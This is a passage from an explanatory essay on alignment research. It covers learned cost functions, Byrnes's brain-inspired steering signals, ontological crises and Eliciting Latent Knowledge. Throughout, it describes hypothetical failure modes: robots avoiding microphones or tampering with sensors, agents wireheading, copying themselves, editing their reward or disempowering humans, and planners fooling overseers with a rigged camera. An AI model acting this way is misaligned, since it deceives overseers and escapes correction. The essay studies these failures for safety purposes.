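| Grips a dangerously hot pan | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | (1, 0.9) |
| Reaches to the far left, normal heat | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | −3 | (0.1, 0.9) |

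When the planner next simulates gripping the hot pan, the critic gives the plan a cost of 2.7 instead of 0. The cost of reaching to the far left falls from 3 to 0.3. The critic needed no human labels or information about the encoder's rotation to make these corrections. In practice the critic would learn from the latent state a moment before each reading, so that its predicted cost rises before the gripper touches the pan.

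But the robot had to grip a hot pan to learn this. The second correction might never happen, because a planner that predicts a high cost on the left will keep the robot away, and the robot will never collect the reading that would correct the prediction. Such false alarms can persist unless something like LeCun's curiosity drive makes the robot explore the places it avoids.

### The brain as a worked case

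Byrnes argues that the brain evolved a similar arrangement. His essay *Two Subsystems* (2022, revised January 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90 per cent of it and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified rules, such as getting goosebumps in the cold. It also sends the signals that train the learning subsystem.

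Evolution faced the same problem as an engineer who has to write a cost for an encoder that does not exist yet. To a mouse, a dark shape expanding overhead often means a bird of prey. The visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, so they cannot wire those neurons to an escape reaction. According to Byrnes, this is why the brainstem has its own visual processor, the superior colliculus, whose detectors are crude but present from birth. Byrnes says he would build a second visual system into an artificial general intelligence (AGI) too, although some writers regard the one in the brain as redundant.

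*Thought assessors* connect the two parts. Each learns to predict one steering signal, such as goosebumps, crying or the urge to flee, from activity in the learning subsystem. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk says that Byrnes expects perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. LeCun's critic, by contrast, outputs a single number, so a fixed circuit could not use it to tell an expected burn from an expected low battery.

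Fear of spiders shows how an assessor works. The brainstem detects a skittering shape, raises the heart rate and forces attention onto the spider. If the assessor failed to predict this reaction, it adjusts its connections to whatever the cortex is representing, which is now mostly the spider. When somebody later says there is a spider behind you, the brainstem detects nothing, but the assessor responds to the thought, and the brainstem can accept its prediction and produce the reaction.

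LeCun's critic has no equivalent of this last step, in which a prediction becomes part of the signal. Byrnes points out that without this step, you could end the unpleasantness by closing your eyes, and you would eventually learn that unseen spiders are harmless. The robot in the earlier example would be exploiting the same gap if it turned its camera away.

### How an insult could reach an innate circuit

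In *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, Byrnes considers an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. You need learned concepts of Rita, politics and implication to understand the remark, yet it hurts, and Byrnes believes the hurt depends on innate circuitry. How a fixed circuit can respond to a learned concept is a version of the *symbol grounding problem*, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. An assessor cannot solve it alone, because it needs a signal to predict. Insults, unlike spiders, have no typical shape, and no innate detector recognises them.

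Byrnes gives his current answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026), a preprint that he last updated in May 2026. Applied to Rita, the proposed mechanism works like this:

1. An assessor learns to recognise your own displeasure. Its input is the cortex's learned concepts of bodily feelings, and its target is the brainstem's displeasure signal. It learns only while you are paying attention to your own body. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe on a neural network.
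2. Experience also teaches the cortex what tends to accompany displeasure, such as a frown or a sharp tone.
3. Rita turns to you and speaks. Innate detectors for faces and voices trigger a "social attention reflex", which directs your attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body.
4. The concepts of bodily feelings no longer have to match your own state. They settle into whatever best fits the scene, so Rita's tone and words activate the concept of displeasure.
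5. The assessor responds to that concept just as it would if the displeasure were yours. Its learning rate is now zero, so the mismatch with your actual state does not train the response away.
6. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes the output to the steering subsystem, which can treat it as a sign that another person is displeased.
7. A further circuit converts this into a good or bad feeling. The displeasure of someone you regard as a friend feels bad, and that of an enemy feels good. The effect is stronger if the encounter matters more to you.

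The simplest formula with this behaviour multiplies three numbers: how friendly you feel towards the person, how much is at stake, and how pleased the person seems. If Rita's pleasure is −0.5 and the stakes are 2, the result is −1 for a friend (friendliness 1) and +1 for an enemy (friendliness −1). The same circuit therefore produces both compassion and spite, so an engineer who copied it would have to control very carefully which people the machine treats as enemies.

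The reflex is strongest when people look at you or speak to you, and their feelings at those moments are often about you. Byrnes argues that, as a result, a circuit that responds to other people's feelings also makes you want to be liked, and that this is why Rita's low opinion hurts.

The assessor's labels come from your own displeasure, never from Rita's. You feel displeasure often enough to keep the assessor matched to the cortex's concept of displeasure as that concept drifts, and the same assessor then works for Rita. This requires the cortex to represent your feelings and hers in overlapping ways. One reader doubted that the thought "she's happy" resembles the experience of happiness closely enough. Byrnes replied that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts that share the concept of juggling, and that feelings could work the same way.

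### What neuroscience supports

Byrnes is most confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the basic assessors. He feels "pretty good" about his account of how the brain might read other people's feelings, and calls the specific circuits for compassion and spite speculative and at best oversimplified. Evidence from other researchers weakens in roughly the same order. It includes *A role for the superior colliculus in the modulation of threat responsiveness* (2012), which reviews research on primates, and several studies described in the Asterisk essay.

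| Part of the account | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| Innate visual detectors | Research implicates the primate superior colliculus in recognising snakes and emotional faces |
| Many specialised steering circuits | A disproportionate number of mouse cell types occur in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem; circuits in the mouse hypothalamus influence loneliness and mating |
| Many separate training signals | Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre |
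| Training signals that depend on learned content and can switch off | Dopamine neurons in young songbirds respond to how well a note matches a memorised song, but not during courtship |
| Reading others' feelings through one's own | Rats free trapped companions they are friendly with, but simpler mechanisms could explain this |

The songbird result is the closest to what an engineer would want to copy. The bird compares each note with a song it remembers from an older bird, so the training signal for its singing depends on something it has learned. When it sings to a mate, the error signals stop and the song stays as it is. This shows that a brain can pause learning according to the social situation, but it doesn't show that people use such a pause to recognise feelings.

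The Asterisk essay describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", although its author has reason to welcome it, having proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialised cost functions. Byrnes suggests testing the theory directly by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its outgoing connections, and checking whether one of the target cell groups controls the social attention reflex.

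### Can the predictors keep up?

A reader of Byrnes's essay on symbol grounding noted that the learning subsystem never stops changing. The reader argued that the assessors will slowly lose accuracy if they don't keep up, and that a rapidly improving AGI would need assessors for kindness that stay accurate as it changes.

The reader was commenting on Byrnes's sketch of imprinting in geese. A gosling follows whatever suitable object it saw 13 to 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector trains a "mommy" assessor during those hours, after which the error signal stays at zero for life. The assessor is then fixed, like LeCun's intrinsic cost, and takes a learned representation as input. Another commenter replied that a mother goose's appearance hardly changes, but that helps only if the gosling's representation of her doesn't change either.

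Byrnes accepted that degradation was possible and doubted that the assessor could fix it directly, because the assessor has no "independent ground truth" after the critical period. The assessor might treat anything it recognised with 95 per cent confidence as certain and train on that. He wrote that this could keep it responding to the real mother or gradually make it respond to patterns in noise. The goose might instead drop the mechanism as it grows up and stay with familiar geese.

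Byrnes suspects that the problem is mild in people. A reader of the preprint inferred that someone who saw no human face for months might lose their empathy. Byrnes did not think the theory predicts this, since representations may change much more slowly. Adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, which suggests to him that the brain's concepts stay in roughly the same place after early childhood. Dingeto's frozen probes failed quickly, so engineers cannot count on the same stability in artificial networks.

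The faster the drift, the more often a signal has to arrive to keep its predictor accurate. If the drift is 0.1 degrees a day, as assumed earlier, and each signal corrects the predictor completely, the predictor would still pick up 99.9 per cent of the quantity after a month without a signal, but only 29 per cent after two years. A battery gauge sends a signal continuously, so its predictor would stay accurate. A factory robot might go years without injuring anyone, and without injury signals to correct it, its injury predictor would become less accurate.

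Rare events also give a predictor too little data to identify which features signal danger. Another reader asked what happens if a spider lands on an exercise bike in a dark basement. Byrnes answered that the assessor would treat the bike, the basement and the lighting each as weak evidence of danger, and would need repeated experience to tell which of them predict it. After a robot's single accident, the critic would likewise have to assign some blame to everything that was present.

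### What a signal stands for

Goslings also imprint on boots and boxes. The assessor is trained on the result of a simple visual test, and relearning can only bring it closer to that result. An innate spider detector may react to a centipede and miss a venomous spider that sits still. A critic trained on a battery gauge learns to predict the gauge's reading, so tampering with the gauge would lower the cost as effectively as charging the battery. For this reason, Peter de Blanc objected to defining an agent's goals in terms of its percepts.

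A commenter on Byrnes's work suggested treating the signal as evidence of what is valuable, not as the value itself. An agent unsure whether its signals were accurate would then have a reason to avoid irreversible actions. But someone would still have to specify what the signal is evidence of, which is the same grounding problem.

For social costs, engineers first need a signal. They could train a scream detector on raw sound, freeze it, and let the critic learn which plans lead to screams. Because the detector takes raw sound as input, changes in the encoder would not affect it. Handling people gently would lower this cost, but so would working where the robot's microphone cannot pick up their screams. The detector would also miss the many injured people who never scream.

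Byrnes's mechanism uses the agent's own pain signals, so it doesn't need a detector for other people's pain. A robot could have the face and voice detectors, but its internal signals measure things like voltage and torque. A person can learn from experience that pain goes with wincing. A robot doesn't wince when its battery runs low, so its world model wouldn't obviously represent low charge and human distress in overlapping ways. Engineers might give the robot an artificial pain signal and a face that shows it, but it's an open question whether the overlap would then appear.

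Crude cues can teach a machine some social concepts. The Asterisk essay describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that started with a detector for one object setting another in motion. The object causing the motion was often a hand, so the model used these events as labels to learn to recognise hands. It then learned to detect where people were looking, from the assumption that people tend to look towards hands. Hands and gaze are visible, however, and nobody has written a comparable starting cue for distress or respect. In a comment under his 2023 critique of LeCun, Byrnes guessed that the human brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, lines of pseudocode, and said nobody knows what those lines are.

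### Harms that no sensor reports

A predictor that keeps learning can also learn that a harmful plan is harmless. Suppose the critic in the heat example predicts screams instead of temperature, and assigns a cost of 2.7 to a plan that injures someone. The robot carries out the plan where the microphone can't pick up the screams, so the reading is 0. The error is −2.7, and the same update rule lowers the predicted cost of repeating the plan to 0.27. The rule would make the same update if nobody had been hurt, because the reading would also be 0.

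*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) calls on researchers to find reward functions for reinforcement learning (rewards act like costs with the sign reversed) that don't produce ruthless, power-seeking agents. Byrnes takes human social instincts as proof that such functions exist. He argues that rewards based only on visible behaviour and its results won't work, because a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught.

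Byrnes's alternative is to let thoughts trigger the signal as well. He imagines being offered a small bubble tea for his wife in exchange for destroying a planet of peaceful aliens, too far away for anyone to find out. He would refuse, because just thinking about their suffering feels bad. In his account, the brain's detector for other people learns only when someone is physically present. At other times it keeps responding but stops updating, so people don't learn from an absent friend's silence that harming the friend is fine. For the robot, this would mean updating the scream predictor only when a separate detector confirms that a person is within earshot.

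This pause conflicts with the need to follow drift. While updates are off, the predictor stays fixed but the latent space it reads from keeps changing, so its predictions stay accurate only if the robot meets people often enough. Byrnes describes a related dilemma. An agent that keeps learning from its reward also learns the reward's flaws, and might kidnap people's families to extract positive feedback, but an agent that stops learning too soon has to apply its early, rough concepts to situations it has never met. He says he has no elegant solution.

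Letting thoughts trigger the signal also makes the fixed part of the design depend on the latent space again, because the hardwired circuit now responds to a learned predictor's output. A strong planner could look for thoughts that the predictor misjudges. A reader raised a similar worry by asking why people don't convince themselves that everyone around them is happy. Byrnes answered that they can do so only to a limited extent, because the brain trains its world model to predict what happens, not to produce pleasant beliefs. LeCun's plan to pass gradients of the cost back into perception would weaken this separation between learning to predict and learning to reduce the cost.

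Some harms happen before the critic can be corrected. If it underestimates the cost of a plan to copy the agent onto outside computers, or to edit its reward function, it gets its error signal only after the agent has carried out the plan. To address this, Byrnes suggests judging what happens during a plan as well as its outcome. An agent that only wanted humans to end up in control could disempower them and restore their power much later. Wanting humans to *remain* in control would rule this out. LeCun's guardrails apply to every imagined state for a similar reason. But "humans remain in control" is a concept cost, and no sensor measures it.

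Even if the reward had the right form, engineers would have to find the right strengths for its parts by experiment, and Byrnes warns that the tests would differ from the real world. An AI might feel compassion for other AIs but not for people. He also notes that a reward function has to be executable code, whereas a description of good motives can mention a human or a shutdown switch without saying which learned variables represent them. In the revised *Two Subsystems*, he lists doing whatever a human supervisor wants among the drives a programmer might want, but notes that no one knows how to implement it.

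## The ontological crisis and the search for a translation

Code for a reward or a cost has to refer to things in the world through some model of it, and an agent that keeps learning may replace that model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the result an *ontological crisis*. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects it uses to model the world. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the definition no longer applies to anything.

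An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its sensor readings, because those stay the same when its model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way and maximises the numbers arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and manipulating it may be easier than making them. He prefers to keep the goal defined in terms of the world and translate it whenever the model changes.

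### A map from new states to old ones

Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The programmers wrote a utility function U that gives every state in O₀ a number, with higher numbers for better states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state in O₁ to a state in O₀, or to a probability distribution over several. The translated goal is then

U∘φ

which means applying φ first and U second. To evaluate a new state, the agent finds its old counterpart and looks up the old utility.

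To choose φ, de Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the new state produces an observation. A matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from any state to any other under action x, and a matrix A holds the probabilities of each observation in each state. He also introduces a map in the other direction and calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps should let each model simulate the other:

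φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action x

The first formula, read from right to left, translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of the action there, and translates the answer back. The result should match the new model's own prediction. Both models should also predict the same observations:

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He adds up the mismatches and searches for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the total. The method doesn't use the states' names, so it would work even if nobody had labelled the new model.

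### Four cells become five

De Blanc tests the criterion on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The search starts from random maps and improves them step by step. It found several different solutions, and the table shows the φ from the best of ten runs. The last column adds a second goal, standing in the second cell from the left, to show what the same map does with it.

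| New cell | Old counterpart under φ | Translated goal: right end | Translated goal: second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (50.3%) or cell 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | Cell 4 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect. The sensors contribute a lot to this result because only the right end of either corridor produces the observation "right end". Matching cell 5 with any other old cell would therefore predict the wrong observation.

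The cells between the ends all look the same, so only the effects of movement can distinguish them. A four-cell model cannot reproduce those effects exactly. A step right from cell 4 translates perfectly, but a step right from cell 3, which should lead to cell 4, does so with a probability of only 36 per cent in the published matrices. The other outcomes are the right end, at 50 per cent, and staying in cell 3, at 14 per cent.

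De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it as a starting point. It handles only finite models, and only small ones, because large ones take too much computation. It can also get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one, and it assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors, actions and time steps. He leaves continuous models, which would include latent spaces, to others.

### Describing a goal before the model exists

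The method also requires that somebody understood the first model well enough to write U. De Blanc notes that this is likely if a programmer designed the model, but less likely if an agent learned it from experience. In the second case, a designer would have to describe the goal without knowing how the agent will represent it.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposed doing this in two steps. The agent learns a model of its environment, and an algorithm then searches the model for structures that match a specification prepared in advance, which might be text, pictures or sounds. If the goal were "John Smith is healthy", the algorithm would have to find the part of the model that represents John Smith and then the part that represents his health.

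His worked example has three on-off variables, s, r and v, of which the agent can observe only s and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, v takes the previous value of r, and s follows a fixed rule that fails 1 per cent of the time. The goal is to set a switch to match "the environment variable that is not observed". The observations repeat in a cycle of seven patterns, which two on-off variables cannot produce, so the agent must add a third variable to its model. The specification then refers to this third variable, although the designer did not know how the agent would represent it.

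Hibbard wanted to prevent agents from tampering with their own observations. His agent can replace its observations with anything, but this would make it worse at tracking r. With accurate observations it can always set the switch correctly, but after 100 steps without them it would be right only about two-thirds of the time. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later proved a related result for goals that depend only on an inner state unaffected by the agent's self-deception, though Hibbard told its authors that his own functions were different in spirit.

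The proposal assumes that the matching algorithm exists. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the model or several things, and that the match may change as the agent learns. If a better model had two unobserved variables instead of one, his example goal would become ambiguous. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the idea, points out that such a goal depends on the agent's whole history, because the model does. New observations can therefore change which outcomes the agent prefers even if nobody edits the specification.

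In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) criticises a proposal of Hibbard's that closely resembles LeCun's cost for human joy. In 2001 Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, then building an agent to produce as many of them as possible. Soares objects that such an agent would mostly make cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, and Hibbard has accepted the criticism. Finding the structure that matches a specification doesn't help if the specification leaves out something people care about, such as whether the smiling figure is alive.

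### Diamonds after the discovery of the nucleus

To separate the two difficulties, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose a goal whose definition seems complete. In *Diamond maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond has a precise physical definition, carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so any remaining difficulty must come from linking the definition to the agent's model.

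In Soares's example of what could go wrong, programmers look inside the agent's first model, find how it represents atoms, and write code that counts the suitable carbon atoms. The agent then develops nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. The code counts zero diamonds in every future the new model predicts.

This does not make the agent harmless. Suppose it assigns 99.9 per cent probability to nuclear physics and 0.1 per cent to theories in which atoms are still basic. The expected amount of diamond from a plan is

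0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (diamond the plan makes if atoms are basic)

The first term is the same for every plan, so the second determines the choice. The agent would therefore act entirely on theories it considers almost certainly false. Yudkowsky's companion article, *Ontology identification*, gives an example. An agent that can only imagine worlds of classical atoms might explain its quantum experiments by supposing that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the computer.

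A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep making diamond. The article calls this *utility rebinding* and reports that nobody has a formula for it. One proposal is to write a program that searches a model for things with the right structure, such as objects bonded to four others of the same kind, and rerun it whenever the model changes. Another is to look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Both require a model whose internal structure people understand well enough to search. AIXI would not qualify, because its hypotheses can be any programs that predict its inputs, and there is no general way to find a diamond inside an arbitrary program.

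Soares suggests keeping the labelled examples and reinterpreting them each time the agent finds a better explanation of its observations. This resembles refitting a readout to a retrained encoder. He considers the approach promising but far from usable, partly because people describe goals at several levels of detail. An engineer, for example, thinks about the shape of an aeroplane's wing, not its atoms. Nobody has worked out how an agent should combine these levels in one model.

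Even if the agent could ask its programmers, its goal system would need a definition of "programmer" that also survived the change of model. An agent that believed programmers were made of basic carbon atoms might be unable to find any after the change.

*Ontology identification* argues that this problem would arise long before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first. Retraining an encoder is one such change of representation.

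### Values defined in a person's own model

People have changed their theories of physics several times without losing their goals, which suggests that a solution may exist. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) doubts that they have really faced the problem. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house, using a model of everyday objects. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it crashes when it receives particles.

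According to Dai, people avoid the robot's problem by keeping their old models. Someone who learns particle physics still thinks in terms of people and things, and uses the new theory only for particular calculations. They never have to work out which movements of particles constitute pain, because their everyday model treats pain almost as a label attached to a person. Dai expects this to stop working if minds can be copied or merged. He also says there may be no principled translation, since evolution assembled human models from many unrelated parts.

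A commenter replied that preferences about everyday objects already apply to the physical world, because the world determines a person's model in a specific way. One can therefore combine the process that turns the world into the model with the one that turns the model into a value judgement. In encoder notation, this is G(Enc_old(x)), a cost that keeps its original encoder. This cost is defined for anything the old encoder can process. It also preserves every mistake the old encoder makes, and Dai's worry is about situations that the old model handles badly.

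John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why preserving those mistakes matters. People value things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light reaching their eyes. They want others to *be* happy, not just to look happy. But these things are variables in a person's own model of the world, and some may correspond to nothing real. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. The AI will make wrong predictions if it uses the person's model, but the goal may be undefined in a better one.

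In another of his examples, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. People give low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news, but they miss a genocide that none of the pictures show, so the AI learns to prefer genocides that stay out of the news. The robot guardrails trained on labelled images have the same weakness, because a rater can label only visible harm.

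### When a translation must exist

Unlike ghosts, trees form a recurring pattern that helps to predict the world, so a very different mind would probably represent them too. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but use different hidden variables to explain them. A hidden variable Λ in one model is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

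- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Measuring any moderately large part of the gas reveals it, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one part gives almost no further information about the motion in a distant part.

By the theorem, if Λ is a natural latent, it must be a function of the other model's hidden variables, provided that those variables also satisfy mediation. In de Blanc's terms, some φ exists for this quantity. This holds because X₁ and X₂ each contain Λ, and mediation means that the other model's hidden variables account for all the information X₁ and X₂ share. Only natural latents have this guarantee. The other model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, so a quantity that every such model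 determines must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

The result allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

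This suggests basing fixed costs on hazards that can be detected independently in several places. The heat of a pan might qualify if thermal images of two separate patches each reveal it. A hand that only one of two cameras can see would fail the redundancy condition for those two views. A natural latent does not always exist, and where it does, the theorem doesn't provide the map or identify which variables to use. A JEPA may also fail the mediation condition, because it can discard details that its training does not reward, including ones that two parts of a scene share.

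### Translating the model or imitating the labeller

Even if a translation exists, training may find something else that fits the labels equally well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and a planner chooses the plan whose forecast looks best to people. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it on its pedestal.

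To predict that misleading video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The researchers therefore consider training a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the training answers in cases simple enough for them to understand. At least two kinds of reporter could learn to answer all of these correctly:

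- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator searches those points for the diamond.
- A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

They differ only when people would be fooled, and nobody can label those cases correctly. Training might produce either one.

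The researchers test several remedies by looking for counterexamples. In one, people would adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the videos, then use it to label harder cases. This fails if the most accurate model has no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", a situation they call *ontology mismatch*. People could then use the model to predict the video but would not know how to read anything else from it. The researchers consider a jump from everyday objects to atoms a useful illustration but an unlikely form of mismatch. They worry more about models whose internal concepts are messy and unlike anything a person would recognise, though no more or less detailed than human ones.

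Their report also contains a direct reply to de Blanc. Suppose that in state X a thief has taken the diamond and rigged the camera so that everything looks like state Y, where the diamond is safe. If people cannot detect the tampering, the map that best reproduces their model's dynamics and observations sends X to Y. The translated goal then assigns the maximum score to a successful theft. Here the sensors that correctly matched the ends of the corridor would produce the wrong map.

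The researchers also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the exact details of one predictor and produces gibberish if they change, whereas a human simulator needs only the predicted video and continues to work. The penalty has a loophole, since a human simulator could check which predictor it is reading and give nonsense answers for every predictor except the original. The observation still matters for retraining, because a frozen danger readout that still works after the encoder changes may be tracking what people can see on camera rather than the danger itself.

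The researchers also look for statistical signs of a human simulator. Suppose that when the vault takes an innocuous-looking step, the camera is tampered with 49 per cent of the time and the diamond is really safe 1 per cent of the time. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the step would consider the two explanations equally likely, so a human simulator reports tampering in 25 per cent of cases and safety in another 25 per cent, but almost never both. A direct translator reports the true figures. The strong negative correlation between the simulator's reports of tampering and safety could expose it, although a more elaborate simulator could learn to hide the correlation.

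If the researchers had to act immediately, they would train many varied reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. Engineers could do the same with several danger readouts on one latent space, as long as the readouts do not all miss the same dangers.

### How far a retrained encoder fits the pattern

Retraining an encoder under a frozen cost has the main features of de Blanc's crisis. The cost G is a fixed goal, the old latent space plays the part of O₀, and the new one plays the part of O₁. The remedy also has the same form:

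G(φ(z_new)), with φ(z) = Mz + b

This is U∘φ, where the map φ consists of a matrix M and a shift b. In the idealised JEPA, M is a rotation. In tests on language models, maps of the more general matrix-and-shift form restored most of the frozen probes.

Dai's robot crashes because particles are the wrong type of input. Here the failure causes no crash, because a retrained encoder still produces a list of 192 numbers and the old cost accepts any such list.

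| Agent | What the unchanged goal returns after the change |
|---|---|
| Dai's change-collecting robot | An error, so the robot stops |
| Soares's diamond maker | The same value for nearly every outcome |
| Planner with a frozen latent cost | Ordinary-looking scores for the wrong things |

A guardrail that crashed would at least alert someone.

De Blanc's programmer also understood the first model. Anyone can see that the translated corridor goal is right, because "right end" has a meaning in both corridors and the map has only 20 entries. People cannot read a latent space of 192 numbers, and an affine map between two such spaces has 37,056 entries. The designers fitted G to examples, so even a perfect translation would only restore its old behaviour, errors included. Hibbard's problem of finding the right structure in a learned model therefore comes before de Blanc's problem of translating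 it.

In compensation, engineers can run the old and new encoders on the same images and fit φ to the resulting pairs. De Blanc compares only the structure of the two models. His criterion would be weaker for a JEPA, which predicts no pixels and so has nothing equivalent to the observation matrix A. The dynamics would have to identify the map alone:

φ(Pred_new(z, a)) ≈ Pred_old(φ(z), a)

In the idealised world used to prove that a JEPA recovers its variables up to a rotation, every variable changes by the same rule, and the best prediction of the state after z is ρz. Any linear map φ, even one that swaps heat and position, passes the dynamics test there because φ(ρz) = ρφ(z). Paired images rule out the swap. The dynamics test is still a useful additional check because it covers the predicted states that a planner scores, while paired images cover only encoded states.

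The objection about the rigged camera still applies to paired images. As with the toy and kitchen knives, the map can return only states that the old encoder could represent. If the new encoder detects a hand under the tablecloth from a bulge that the old one ignored, the map sends the scene to "empty table". New labels would help only if the labelers notice the bulge.

De Blanc's agent changes its model once, while an encoder in training changes continually. Small changes are easier to translate because the right map is close to the identity. But chained maps accumulate errors, and the corridor matrices give a rough idea of how quickly. Translating the goal of standing in the second of four cells to the five-cell model and back five times lowers the second cell's value from 1 to 0.57 and raises the third cell's from 0 to 0.40. The goal of standing at the right end hardly changes, because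 the sensors identify that cell every time. Hazards that a sensor can confirm should likewise survive repeated translation better than those inferred from context.

### Distinctions the old goal never made

A map φ gives every new state an old counterpart, so U∘φ always returns a value, even when the old goal contains no information about the case. For example, if the agent's original goal was to stand in the second cell of the four-cell corridor, the translated goal assigns 0.5 to the middle cell of the five-cell corridor. That value comes from how the two corridors fit together, not from anything the programmer wanted.

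*Ontology identification* gives a more realistic case. Once the diamond maker learns about neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons. The programmers never considered whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The article compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the abilities people associate with a person but not others. Knowing more about chimpanzee brains does not settle how much to care, so any rule for redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities includes a value judgement.

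A retrained encoder could raise such questions about ordinary objects. If it learned to tell living hands from prosthetic ones, a translated cost would still protect both equally, which is a cautious default. But if the robot has to brush against one of them to catch a falling pan, the old labels provide no reason to choose one over the other.

Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and ask only for correct answers to straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. One response to their work, *Implications of automated ontology identification*, considers what would follow if a method could extend a limited set of factual answers to every case. If extending them correctly required an understanding of human values, the method would have to get that understanding from somewhere other than the answers. A commenter suggested that it came from assuming that a true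 boundary exists between "yes" and "no" in every case. People may not yet have drawn such a boundary for the prosthetic hand.

The alternative is to find the new distinctions and ask people about them. Engineers have an advantage over de Blanc's agent because they can search for pairs of images that the new encoder distinguishes and the old one does not. Most of these pairs would differ in something irrelevant, such as the weave of the tablecloth. Soares foresees this difficulty for any system that queries its operators. Such a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and ask whether happy-looking people need brains only after the operators have lost interest.

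It is unclear how often people would have a ready answer. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, who studies how an AI should extend concepts to new situations, says that a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car, but that in extreme changes of ontology it is "really not clear what to do". The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on the subject usually pick examples with a fairly obvious resolution, like carbon nuclei for the diamond maker. It also describes a scenario in which even the person whose values are at stake would not know how to resolve the crisis.
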